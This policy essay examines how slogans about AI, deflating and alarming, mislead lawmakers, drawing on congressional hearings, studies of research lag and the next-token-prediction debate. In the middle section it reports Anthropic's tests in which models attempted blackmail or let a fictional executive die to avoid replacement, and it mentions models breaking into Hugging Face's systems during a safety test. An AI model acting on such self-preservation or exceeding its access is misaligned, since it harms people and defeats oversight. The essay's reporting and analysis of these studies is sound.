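Russell explained next-word prediction to the senators in some detail but did not find it reassuring. He argued that people write to persuade, to sell things or to win someone's love, so a model that learns to imitate their writing may pick up similar goals, and its makers would have no way to find out which. He cited a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot spent pages urging a journalist to leave his wife. The transcript shows that a model can produce text like that of someone pursuing a goal. It is harder to establish whether anything inside the model corresponds to a goal, partly because, as Russell noted, its makers have no way to check.

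Russell ended this part of his case with an example from physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell concluded that preparing too early for AGI is far better than preparing too late. One mistake can't show how often sceptics are wrong, but his conclusion holds even if the chance that they are wrong is modest, provided that preparing early does little harm compared with a disaster.

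Russell's testimony is also an example of how quickly statements about AI's limits can become outdated. He said that language models could not deliberate for long before answering, because each input passes through a fixed number of layers, and that they still couldn't add long numbers correctly. Little more than a year later, OpenAI released o1, the first of a series of models that work through a problem at length before answering. A staff member who wrote down only the weaknesses Russell listed would have been left with a deflating slogan and missed his next paragraph, which began by warning against complacency because many research groups were already looking for ways around those weaknesses.

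On 17 September 2024 the same subcommittee heard from Helen Toner (2024), a policy researcher at Georgetown University who had sat on OpenAI's board until the previous November. She saw the widest gap between AI companies and policy circles in their views of AGI. Outsiders often treated it as "either a science-fiction pipe dream or a marketing ploy", while scientists and engineers at the companies were seriously trying to build it. Many of them expected to succeed within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three, while also believing the result could be extremely dangerous.

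The companies often said that it was too soon to regulate because the science of AI safety was immature. Toner agreed about the science, but argued that a "wait and see" policy was "totally inadequate" because the same companies kept releasing more capable systems. One of her footnotes cites a later paper by Bowman on how language models improve predictably as investment grows.

Toner was well placed to report what people inside the companies believed, and her evidence counts against the idea that talk of AGI is only marketing. It is weaker evidence that those people were right, because people can sincerely overrate a project they work on, and Toner herself told the senators that experts "disagree wildly" about what to expect. The senators may not have needed much persuading. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, had already said in his opening remarks that AGI was "very far from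 science fiction", according to the hearing record in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024).

Toner asked for transparency rules, research on measuring AI and making it safe, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical experts in government, and clear liability for harm. She argued that these would help with present problems even if AGI took much longer than the companies hoped. Several overlap with what Bender and Vallor had requested. But Toner also wanted Congress to be ready to tighten oversight as systems advance, and Russell wanted a new regulator, licences for providers and a reliable way to shut a system down. A lawmaker who thinks AI will stay roughly as capable as it is now has little reason to support these additional measures.

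### The lag between models and studies of them

Bowman's point about outdated evidence has since come up in the news. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) described an Oxford study in which AI often gave people wrong health advice. The participants had used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, objected that these were old models. By then OpenAI had moved ChatGPT to GPT-5.2. The objection is partly valid, but Axios also reported that most of the wrong advice resulted from how people had asked their questions, which a newer model doesn't automatically fix.

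Three groups measured the lag in 2026, each in a different way, and all found that it had grown since 2023. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models, most of them journal articles, and recorded how old the newest model in each was at publication. The median was 246 days in 2023, 557 days in 2025 and 531 days in 2026. This is shorter than the nearly three years in Bowman's small sample, which came from a different kind of research, but developers now replace models faster. The share of publications that came out after the developer had released a successor to the newest model evaluated rose from 69% in 2023 to 97% in 2026.

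Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) found in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* that the average age of the newest model named in a medical study rose from about four months in early 2023 to eighteen months by mid-2026. They could calculate this only for the 5,775 records that named a model in the title or abstract. Researchers did move to newer models, and if they had kept to the 2023 mix, the average would have reached almost 33 months.

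A model's age is only a rough guide to its ability, since a company may release a strong model and a cheap, weak one on the same day. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) therefore used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number and sets GPT-5 at 150. For each of 12,668 papers, they compared the strongest model evaluated with the best one publicly available at the time of the evaluation. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, a later and larger model from the same company. The papers' lag grew by about four points a year.

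The size of that gap is uncertain, because fewer than one in five papers reported when the researchers ran their tests. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Other assumptions about the missing dates put the overall gap between 3.83 and 14.84 points, and it grew over time under all of them.

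More important for slogans, they estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts stated a conclusion about "AI" or language models in general, rather than about the model tested. The odds of an abstract doing this rose by about 23% a year. Many newer models also have an optional reasoning mode that can change results considerably, but among papers that tested such a model, only 21% of the full texts and 2% of the abstracts said whether it was on. A legislative staffer who reads that "LLMs struggle with legal reasoning" usually can't tell from the abstract how good the tested model was or how the researchers used it.

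Slow peer review explains only part of the lag. Where journals gave the dates, Gabashvili found that the median model was 299 days old when the authors submitted the article, and that publication took another 137 days. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that randomised trials, usually the most trusted kind of medical evidence, had tested older models than any other experimental design, mainly because of which models the researchers chose. About 62% of the trials that named a model had used one from a family that its developer no longer updated, compared with 16% of preprints (papers posted before peer review). Trials of current families were no further behind than other studies, although there were only 22 of them. Bowman had earlier made a similar complaint about BERT.

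None of the three groups repeated old experiments on new models, and newer models may fail in the same way. As Gringras and Salahshoor write, "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." The figures show that a paper's publication date is a poor guide to how recent its technology is.

Governments can test AI models themselves instead of depending on journals. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found rapid improvement in every area it tested, with performance in some of them doubling every eight months. A minister with access to such results has less excuse for relying on an old slogan. But direct testing is falling behind too. Some testers said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that they were getting far less time to study new models, while the models' abilities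 were becoming harder to measure.

### Whether overshooting costs less than hype

Defenders of deflating slogans can accept nearly all of this and still think the slogans are worth using. Lawmakers hear a lot from people who profit when AI sounds impressive. Hendrix records that at the hearing where Toner testified, Senator Josh Hawley complained that executives had given the subcommittee "all kinds of rosy predictions" in which they had a large financial interest. If most of what a committee hears overstates AI, a remark that understates it could leave members closer to the truth than a balanced one would.

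The two mistakes also differ in whom they harm and how much. An official who overrates a program may let it refuse benefits or pick out suspects, harming people who had no say in the matter. On this view, scepticism is safer, because an official who underrates the program keeps the existing staff for another year and can change course later. Even dated studies have some value as an outside check on AI systems. Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, told Axios in February 2026 that without outside research, the only checks are inside the companies that build the systems.

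The evidence on lag shows no sign that researchers chose weak models to make AI look bad. Gringras and Salahshoor had expected papers with negative conclusions to use models further behind the best available than papers with positive ones. They found no clear difference. The estimate was 0.29 points in the opposite direction, with a margin of error that included zero.

Although positive and negative results lag equally, by Bowman's reasoning about successes and failures an old positive result is more likely to hold for the next model than an old negative one. An old success may still have been less solid than it looked. Russell told the Senate that an average human player could beat supposedly superhuman Go programs by using an unusual style of play. But if models mostly improve, a literature a year and a half behind will on balance understate what they can do.

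The insurance argument works best when an official is deciding whether to use a system. Keeping a chatbot out of a benefits office is cautious if the chatbot is worse than people think, and only inconvenient if it is better. The argument works badly when the official is deciding whether to look for danger. A legislator who believes that language models can't plan or carry out an attack may see no need to fund tests of whether they can, and this mistake removes a precaution. Axios reported that OpenAI's models, without human direction, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test in July 2026. Anyone who plans such a test assuming the model is fancy autocomplete will probably build too weak a barrier around it.

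Lawmakers also rarely have to choose between overstating what AI can do and understating it. *Validating Claims About AI*, a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, offers policymakers a way to check claims about AI against the evaluations behind them. Its stated purpose is to cut through hype, but the same check works on claims that AI can't do something. Gringras and Salahshoor reckon that researchers could supply the essential missing conditions in about two sentences: the exact model, the level of ability the paper means to describe, and whether the reasoning mode was on. With a few more words, a witness who would have said that AI gives wrong health advice could say that people who used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ often got wrong health advice, which is still a warning.

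## The case that alarming slogans mislead lawmakers more

Bowman complained about researchers who cite failures that newer models have overcome. People who consider exaggeration the greater danger complain instead that lawmakers hear about abilities and intentions that nobody has found in any model. They argue that this raises expectations and can also misdirect regulation, because a lawmaker who thinks software acts on its own wishes may try to restrain the software and overlook the company that built it.

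### A senator's chemistry claim

On 26 March 2023, Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut with more than a million Twitter followers, wrote that "ChatGPT taught itself to do advanced chemistry". He said that nobody had programmed it to learn the subject, and that it had "decided to teach itself" and then shared what it knew with all its users. He warned that something was coming and that "we aren't ready".

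The Daily Beast's *This Tweet Is Proof Lawmakers Aren’t Ready for the AI Boom* traced the claim, through one unnamed person, to a presentation by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on the harms of technology. One anonymous source is weak evidence, but the dates and wording fit. Boing Boing's *The A. I. Dilemma* (2023) dates the talk to 9 March. The group released it as a podcast episode, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), two days before Murphy's post, and had already shown the slides to heads of institutions in Washington.

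According to a transcript from The Singju Post, the speakers said that AI models had "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry", and that people had discovered this only the week before. They said ChatGPT was better at research chemistry than many AIs trained specifically for it, and that more than 100 million people could now make nerve gas with supplies from Home Depot, an American hardware chain. They cited no study for these claims. Chemistry was the last of several abilities they gave as examples of skills that supposedly appeared without warning as models grew, a description that other researchers have disputed.

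The most likely basis is a paper from February 2023, *Is GPT-3 all you need for low-data discovery in chemistry?*, although this link is inferred from its date and content. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, by training it further on small sets of chemical questions with known answers. They then asked it to predict the properties of other molecules and materials. Jablonka and colleagues report in the published version, *Leveraging large language models for predictive chemistry*, that it did about as well as conventional machine learning or better, especially where chemists had few measurements. They credited "the collective knowledge encoded" in such models.

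A later review, *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), supports the finding but also shows its limits. In one task, predicting how metals combine in alloys, the researchers separately tested GPT-3 on compounds that a Google search didn't find, to guard against memorised answers. But another group tried the method with three other models, and all three did worse than random guessing when they had only 15 examples to learn from.

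If this was the source, the claim changed twice in about six weeks:

| Step | Claim | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper, February | Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to predict chemical properties, and it rivalled specialised programs | |
| Talk, 9 March | Models, including ChatGPT, "silently taught themselves" chemistry | The researchers disappeared, and ChatGPT replaced GPT-3 |
| Murphy's post, 26 March | ChatGPT "decided to teach itself" | The software acquired an intention |

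Harris and Raskin had included a caveat against this last change, telling their audience that they were not describing the models as "agentic", with minds and goals of their own. But someone who has just heard that models silently teach themselves chemistry could easily forget that caveat.

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, replied to Murphy that his description was "dangerously misinformed" and that "every sentence is incorrect". In her newsletter post *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*, she explains that ChatGPT contains no agent that decides to do anything, and that its training data included plenty of text about chemistry. Bender similarly told Gizmodo (2023) that OpenAI, rather than ChatGPT, made the chemistry knowledge available to the public by giving the model an interface for answering questions.

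Murphy replied that it was "easy and fun to terminology shame policymakers on tech". He said he knew that AI doesn't learn as people do and had been "using shorthand". His real concern was the outsourcing of so many human functions to AI. He also accused his critics of trying to bully policymakers out of regulating technology. Mitchell found this strange, since she and many of the other critics wanted tougher rules on transparency and accountability. But she regretted not wording her reply more politely.

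Some slogans are defensible as shorthand. "Taught itself" could be short for "learned from text without anyone writing rules of chemistry", and engineers do call that kind of training self-supervised. "Decided" can't be defended this way, because it isn't short for anything that happened.

### Corrections that overshot

Some of the corrections were slogans too. A note that Twitter users added to Murphy's post called ChatGPT "a system of averages" and described what it does as "not actual learning". Vice's *For the Love of God, AI Chatbots Can’t ‘Decide’ to Do Anything* quoted the note with approval.

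Neither description was accurate, even by what researchers knew in March 2023. A language model can assign probabilities to the next token in a sentence nobody has written before, which has no earlier continuations to average. Engineers adjust the model's parameters during training to lower its average error, but that doesn't make its output an average. In this field, "learning" ordinarily means improving at a task through examples, well enough to handle new ones, and GPT-3 had done that with molecules. "It doesn't learn the way a person does" would have been defensible, and Murphy agreed with it.

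Vice itself explained that language models can pick up a new task from a prompt, which researchers call in-context learning, and this is hard to reconcile with the note. Vice also compared a chatbot's exam results to those of a candidate with an open textbook, but a model can't look things up unless someone connects it to a source. The Daily Beast wrote that ChatGPT can't teach itself anything because it is a "predictive text bot like the one on your phone". Altman later made the same comparison but included the difference in scale. The Daily Beast article also named "GPT-3.4" as one of the models behind ChatGPT, a version that OpenAI never released.

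The claim that "every sentence is incorrect" also went too far. Murphy was right in a narrow sense that no engineer had programmed ChatGPT with rules for complicated chemistry, and "we aren't ready" was an opinion that the Daily Beast shared. Chemists offered a more useful correction when they called ChatGPT's grasp of their subject "superficial and often wrong", because it directly addressed the word "advanced" and anyone with a chemistry textbook could check it.

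### Blackmail at a fictional company

In the chemistry case, the claim had lost its caveats before it reached the Senate. In the second case, however, a lawmaker could put his question directly to the company that had done the research.

In May 2025 Anthropic published a safety report on a new model, Claude Opus 4. In one test, its researchers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to invented emails. The emails implied that the company would soon replace the model and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The researchers also encouraged the model to think about the long-term consequences of its actions. They designed the scenario so that its only real options were to accept replacement or attempt blackmail. In most runs the model threatened to reveal the affair.

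Headlines soon left out the test conditions. The Axios headline *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) did not mention a test. The summary under the headline of Nolan's *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* (2025) explained that the test was fictional.

On 20 June Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several developers. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reported the results for five of them. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme scenario, the model could cancel an emergency alert that would have saved a fictional executive's life. Most of the models took actions that led to the executive's death when they faced replacement and had a goal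 that conflicted with the executive's plans.

The researchers wrote that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real workplaces usually offer better alternatives. They called the scenario with the emergency alert "extremely contrived". But they thought the similar behaviour of models from different companies pointed to "a more fundamental risk", and said the models had "calculated" blackmail to be the best course. Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie, cheat* turned these results into a prediction about any chatbot that someone threatens.

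A blackmail rate of 96% is easy to misread. The chance that a model in an actual office will blackmail someone in this way is the product of two probabilities:

P(blackmail) = P(situation arises) × P(blackmail, given the situation)

The experiment estimated only how often a model makes an attempt once it is in such a position. If, to use an invented number, one office in a million ever put its model there, a 96% rate would mean about one attempt per million offices. Nobody knows the true share of offices, and it could rise as companies give models more access to email and more freedom to act. The test therefore gave lawmakers a reason to ask how companies deploy these systems, but no estimate of how many people were in danger.

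### Dunn's question

Five days after the larger study came out, Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, testified before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), three people describe Anthropic's experiments within about half an hour.

Clark went first and included several caveats. He mentioned the fictional company and said that Claude had attempted blackmail "in some scenarios". He called the situation extreme and experimental, and added, "It is not yet one we see in the real world."

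Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, described the version with the emergency alert. He said that Anthropic had created an AI named Alex, told it that "a human being named Kyle" wanted to replace it, and given it the chance to let Kyle die. He asked Clark to confirm that Alex had chosen "to save itself and, essentially, kill the human". Clark answered that Anthropic puts its models in "edge-case scenarios" and that they sometimes take actions it then has to study. When Krishnamoorthi asked whether that was a yes, Clark said, "Correct."

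Neal Dunn, a Republican from Florida, then said that Claude had tried to blackmail the "chief engineer" to avoid being turned off, using damaging information that it had made no apparent effort to verify. He stressed that this was an experiment, but he found it disturbing that "my computer could turn on me" and use his banking data. He asked Clark, "Should I be worried, and if not, why not?"

| Caveat | Clark's opening statement | Krishnamoorthi | Dunn |
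|---|---|---|---|
| It was an experiment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The company and people were fictional | Yes | No | No |
| It happened only in some runs | Yes | No | No |
| Nobody had seen it in real use | Yes | No | No |
| The researchers had left the model only two options | No | No | No |

Dunn's account also contained some small errors. He was unsure whether the model was "ChatGPT 4" or Claude. He also said that it had acted "despite clear instructions to the contrary", whereas Clark had described only emails implying that the model would soon be replaced. Dunn was drawing on one of Clark's newsletters, so he may not have introduced all of these errors himself.

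The omission in the last row of the table matters more than any of these mistakes. Anthropic's researchers had explained that they deliberately closed off the alternatives to harm, but Clark didn't mention this in the opening statement or in answer to either question. It would have been the most informative reply to Dunn, because a personal computer doesn't normally have to choose between blackmailing its owner and being replaced.

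Clark instead told Dunn not to worry because AI companies do this safety research and publish it, increasingly with government help. He then said Americans might not learn of such behaviour in Chinese models. Dunn asked whether a model could behave well for months and then change. Clark said researchers could build one that did, and that checking a model for this would take one of Anthropic's teams a month. Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better."

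Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, supported Clark's call for more published research but pointed out in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that it "doesn't actually explain why you shouldn't worry." Publishing a test tells people about a danger without removing it. Dunn had accepted that the result came from an experiment and asked how far it applied to ordinary life. Lawmakers should ask this about any laboratory result, and the expert answered it poorly.

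### Misplaced fear, free advertising and lost trust

Critics say alarming slogans direct fear at the wrong thing. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, made this argument to VentureBeat after Murphy's post. He gave the example of Black taxpayers being audited at three times the rate of white taxpayers, which he called an "automated decision system problem", not a problem of sentient AI. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, told Gizmodo that hype distracts people from how much this wave of AI depends on a handful of firms.

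Venkatasubramanian went further and called the talk of alien intelligence "an organized campaign of fear-mongering", though he said he didn't know who was behind it. His evidence was that similar presentations and opinion pieces had appeared at about the same time, but people who sincerely share a fear would produce those too. He did not accuse Murphy of trying to mislead anyone.

Fear can also help companies sell AI. Mitchell wrote that if a product is powerful enough to be frightening, big companies would be foolish not to adopt it. Vice added that firms can more easily dismiss questions about bias when the public expects machine intelligence at any moment. A commercial motive doesn't explain where Murphy's claim came from, since Harris and Raskin were attacking the AI companies. The blackmail test isn't an obvious advertisement either, because few customers want an assistant that threatens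 them.

The hearing offers better evidence that companies can gain from alarm. Clark used the blackmail result to support federal testing of AI models, which would apply to Anthropic too. He also used it in an argument about China, saying, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China," and then recommended tighter controls on advanced chip exports to China. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest of the five blackmail rates that Nolan listed, and Anthropic's model tied for the highest, so the test gives no reason to think Chinese models are more dangerous. Clark's case for the controls had to rest on his other claim, that Chinese developers take fewer precautions.

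The third harm is a loss of trust. Bowman feared that people who hear AI dismissed and then see it work will ignore the next warning. The same could happen to a lawmaker whose alarm turns out to be wrong. The Daily Beast presented Murphy's post as proof of his and his colleagues' ignorance. Meredith Broussard, who studies AI at New York University, was kinder and told Gizmodo that he was "learning in public".

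Murphy's later career shows little sign of lasting damage. By August 2025 he was on *Time* magazine's list of influential people in AI, *TIME100 AI 2025*, in which Perrigo (2025) described him as a key voice on the subject in Congress. He now wrote mostly about job losses and accused the leading companies of a "fraud" on the American people. This put the responsibility on companies, as his critics had wanted, although their criticism may not have been why he did it. He still made sweeping statements, telling a Senate hearing on AI in schools that he didn't think there was "any way to overhype the damage" that AI had done to children's ability to succeed (Office of Senator Chris Murphy's *AI use in classrooms needs a lot more scrutiny*).

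These two cases show that alarming slogans can mislead, but not that they mislead lawmakers more than deflating ones do. Experts corrected Murphy within hours, and Mitchell's reply got more likes than anything else she had posted. The "system of averages" note was also wrong, but it was presented as the correction. Alarming slogans may do less harm if they attract more scrutiny.

### When a wrong warning points the right way

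Defenders of alarming slogans can reply that a warning may be right about where things are heading even if its details are wrong. Mowshowitz harshly criticized Congress for discussing AI through "half-right" associations, but thought these could still lead members to some obvious truths. At the June hearing, Krishnamoorthi played a film clip of humans fighting a rogue AI army. A few moments later he made a proposal that doesn't depend on the film, arguing that companies should not release AI, American or Chinese, until they know it is safe.

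Murphy's chemistry claim looks better now than it did in 2023. Ostarkov, Semakin and colleagues compared general AI models with other researchers' chemistry models in *General-purpose foundation models surpass specialized ones on chemical property prediction tasks* (October 2026). For each of six properties, they showed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 60 molecules with their known values and asked it to predict the values for 40 others. They repeated this 15 times with different selections of molecules. GPT-6 Astra beat the best chemistry model on five of the six properties.

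On those five tasks, a score of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.97 on the energy released when a molecule dissolves in water, against 0.63 for the best chemistry model, and 0.60 against 0.28 on how readily a molecule dissolves in fat. It lost on the sixth task, predicting whether a molecule blocks a particular enzyme. The specialised models also caught up with more data. For one property, they almost matched GPT-6 Astra once both had 1,000 examples.

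Memorisation complicates the results for another model, Claude Opus 5.5. It predicted well even after the researchers had made the example values useless by shuffling them, which suggests that it may have seen the answers in training. It could also have ignored the shuffled values and relied on what it knew about chemistry, as a human chemist might.

In 2023 researchers had to fine-tune GPT-3 to get good predictions, whereas GPT-6 Astra needed only a prompt. A lawmaker who took Murphy's post to mean that general chatbots would become good at chemistry without anyone building them for it would have been right. But Ostarkov and colleagues attribute the result to training on human knowledge about molecules and the laws that govern them, which was also Mitchell's explanation and contradicts Murphy's claim that "it decided to teach itself". Predicting how well a compound dissolves also falls far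 short of making nerve gas from hardware supplies.

What Congress can do depends on why a model knows chemistry. If the knowledge comes from the training data and methods, Congress can ask developers what went into training and require them to test for dangerous knowledge before release. It can do little if the model decided to learn chemistry. One slogan that held up is also a poor basis for judging alarming slogans in general. In the same talk, Harris and Raskin predicted that 2024 would be "the last human election", which is too vague to check.

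Later events support the blackmail warning less directly. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety test in July 2026, they harmed a real company without human direction. Dunn was right to ask whether dangerous behaviour could spread beyond an experiment, and AI executives' warnings that September gave lawmakers still more reason to ask. But the break-in involved no blackmail, and it isn't evidence that a model will act against its owner to avoid being replaced. Evidence of that would have to come from ordinary use, or from a test in which the model had a harmless alternative.

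## Does predicting the next word limit what a model can do?

Some of the people who corrected Chris Murphy's post about chemistry used another slogan, that a chatbot only predicts the next word. Bender's testimony relied on the same idea. The slogan combines a claim about training (engineers built the model by rewarding good predictions of the next token) with a claim about output (the model writes one token at a time). The word "only" adds a claim about ability, that a system trained and run this way can't do anything harder than guess words.

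The claim that models are trained to predict the next word is true of the first stage of training but leaves out the later stages. The claim that they produce one word at a time is true of ordinary chatbots. Neither claim is enough to establish what a model can do. People also speak one word at a time, and a listener can't tell from that alone how far ahead the speaker has thought.

### What training rewards

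Training minimises the average loss per token, which for a whole body of text is:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ ln p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), summed from t = 1 to t = N

- L is the average loss, and θ (theta) stands for all of the model's parameters.
- N is the number of tokens in the text, and x_t is the token at position t.
- p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) is the probability that a model with those parameters gives to the token x_t when its input is the tokens before it.
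- Σ means adding up the logarithms for every position, and 1/N turns the total into an average.
- The minus sign makes the loss positive, because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative.

The loss depends only on the probabilities the network produces, so a memorised list, a rule of thumb and a correct calculation get the same loss if they produce the same probabilities.

Suppose the text is "17 × 23 =" and the next token is "391", treating each number as one token for simplicity. A network could narrow down the answer in steps:

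| What the network has worked out | Numbers left | Probability of 391 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer has three digits | 900 | 0.001 | 6.80 |
| It is also between 350 and 450 and ends in 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| It also leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 9 | 1 | close to 1 | close to 0 |

The second row comes from two facts. Both 17 and 23 are near 20, so their product is near 400, and 7 × 3 ends in 1, so the product does too. The third row comes from dividing by 9, which leaves a remainder of 8 for 17 and 5 for 23. Those remainders multiply to 40, which leaves 4 when divided by 9, so the product of 17 and 23 also leaves 4. Schools don't teach multiplication this way, but a network that could do this for every pair of two-digit numbers would be multiplying.

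A model could have memorised the product of every pair of two-digit numbers, since there are only 8,100 such pairs. But there are about 81 billion billion pairs of ten-digit numbers, far more than any training text could contain. To give a high probability to the right answer for pairs it has never seen, a model needs some way to compute the product.

This argument shows what abilities good prediction would require, but not that any given model has them. The loss is an average over all tokens, and hard multiplication problems are a tiny part of what people write. If one token in a million were the answer to such a problem (an invented figure), learning to multiply perfectly would lower the average loss by less than 0.00001. A model could predict text very well and still be unable to multiply, so only a test on unseen numbers would show whether it can.

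*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) applies the same reasoning to knowledge of the world. A model that has to predict the words in a physics textbook would benefit from some internal grasp of physics. The paper also acknowledges that training puts "no direct pressure" on a model to represent the world or the truth. The formula rewards predicting what people wrote, including their mistakes. If most web pages wrongly gave 381 as the answer to 17 × 23, the model with the lowest loss would favour 381. The training task therefore limits how far the model's answers track the truth, but not how complicated its calculations can be.

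### What post-training changes

Post-training can remove part of this limit. A program that checks arithmetic rewards the correct answer, 391, no matter how many web pages give 381. Human raters reward answers they like, which may not be true. In both cases the target is no longer the next token of an existing text, so it is wrong to describe finished chatbots as "trained only to predict the next word". Lin (2026) adds in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that post-training changes the same parameters that hold a model's knowledge and skills, so it can't be removed like a filter to leave a plain word predictor.

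Philosophers disagree about whether this makes the whole slogan false. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that it does, because a thing's function can change when its makers start improving it for a new use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once the manufacturer added colours and moulds for children. WD-40 was designed to drive water out of machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but there is little evidence that the company altered it for that purpose, so on this account it remains a water displacer. Language models resemble Play-Doh, because developers retrain them to answer questions and give advice.

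Shanahan takes the opposite view, that a model after post-training is still a model of how tokens are distributed in human language, only "slightly skewed" towards what raters approve of. Both sides agree on how engineers made the model but disagree about how to describe it.

The WD-40 example also shows why lawmakers don't need to resolve whether prediction is a language model's only function. WD-40 lubricates well whether or not lubrication is its function, and a language model could be good at finding flaws in software even if nobody built it for that. Grzankowski and colleagues warn that if everyone thought AI systems were just next-token predictors, people would find it hard to see how these systems could threaten humanity's existence. People may react that way, but the conclusion wouldn't follow even if prediction were a model's only function, because the danger depends on what the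 model can do.

Their other argument, about explanation, is more useful for policy. They imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so prediction can't explain why the first can list pitchers from the 1970s but can't help with whisking an egg. An explanation has to include what each model has learned. Similarly, a regulator can't tell whether a model could help someone make a weapon from the fact that it predicts tokens, since models that could and models that couldn't both do that.

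### Writing one token at a time

Writing one token at a time does impose the limit Russell described to the Senate, which is that a model can do only so much calculation before producing each token. That may not be enough for a long multiplication. The usual solution is to have the model write out intermediate steps. To multiply 17 by 23, for example, it can write 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 3 = 51, and 340 + 51 = 391. Each step is easier to predict than the final answer would have been, and the model can use the earlier steps as input for the later ones.

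Shanahan described this technique in 2022 and insisted that it was still next-token prediction, calling that "an engineering fact". He found it noteworthy that prediction was enough to solve some reasoning problems the model hadn't seen, though unreliably. By late 2026 AI models had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades.

Tools extend a model's abilities further. Software around the model can treat certain tokens as a command to search a database, run code or press a button on a website. The software carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues. To find 17 × 23, the model only has to write a request to a calculator. Every token is still a prediction, but some now have effects outside the conversation.

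Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, a system that connects a language model to public genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a set of genetics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Some of that gap could come from differences between the models, but another comparison used only GPT-4. Adding search results to its input improved its factual accuracy by 33% to 49% on questions about current facts. Lin therefore recommends that anyone describing an AI system's abilities name its tools and settings as well as its training.

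Lin also finds traces of the slogan in official rules. The Association for Psychological Science warns authors that language models can produce text that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin objects that the warning treats linguistic and scientific plausibility as opposites and ignores whether the system had access to sources or whether anyone checked the result. His reading is a little harsh, since the association warns only that models *can* produce such text, which is true. But a rule based on the warning might treat a chatbot that works from memory and one that consults the literature as equally unreliable.

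In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers tested whether a program that writes one token at a time can plan. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, and broke its internal activity down into "features", patterns that often correspond to a recognisable idea. They then asked the model for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

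The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. They had expected it to work out the rhyme at the end of the line. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the line ended in "habit". Suppressing the feature for the rhyme itself produced "jaguar", according to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*. The planned word also affected the words leading up to it, such as "like". In 25 other poems, the researchers inserted a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. With "green" inserted after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

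The LessWrong discussion *tracing the thoughts of a large language model* quotes a smaller example from one of the researchers. Suppose someone asks a model what to call a person who studies the stars. To answer "An astronomer", the model has to choose "An" over "A" before it has produced the word that determines the choice. The training task can therefore reward looking ahead, even though each prediction covers only one token.

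In the same study, researchers examined how the model added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the answer, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ended in 5. Together they produced 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. A chatbot's explanation of how it reached an answer may be a prediction of how a person would explain it.

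The researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, perhaps because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The couplet shows that a model can plan ahead while writing one token at a time, but it doesn't show whether next-token prediction alone would have produced the planning, because Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been through post-training.

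### A game board and a street map

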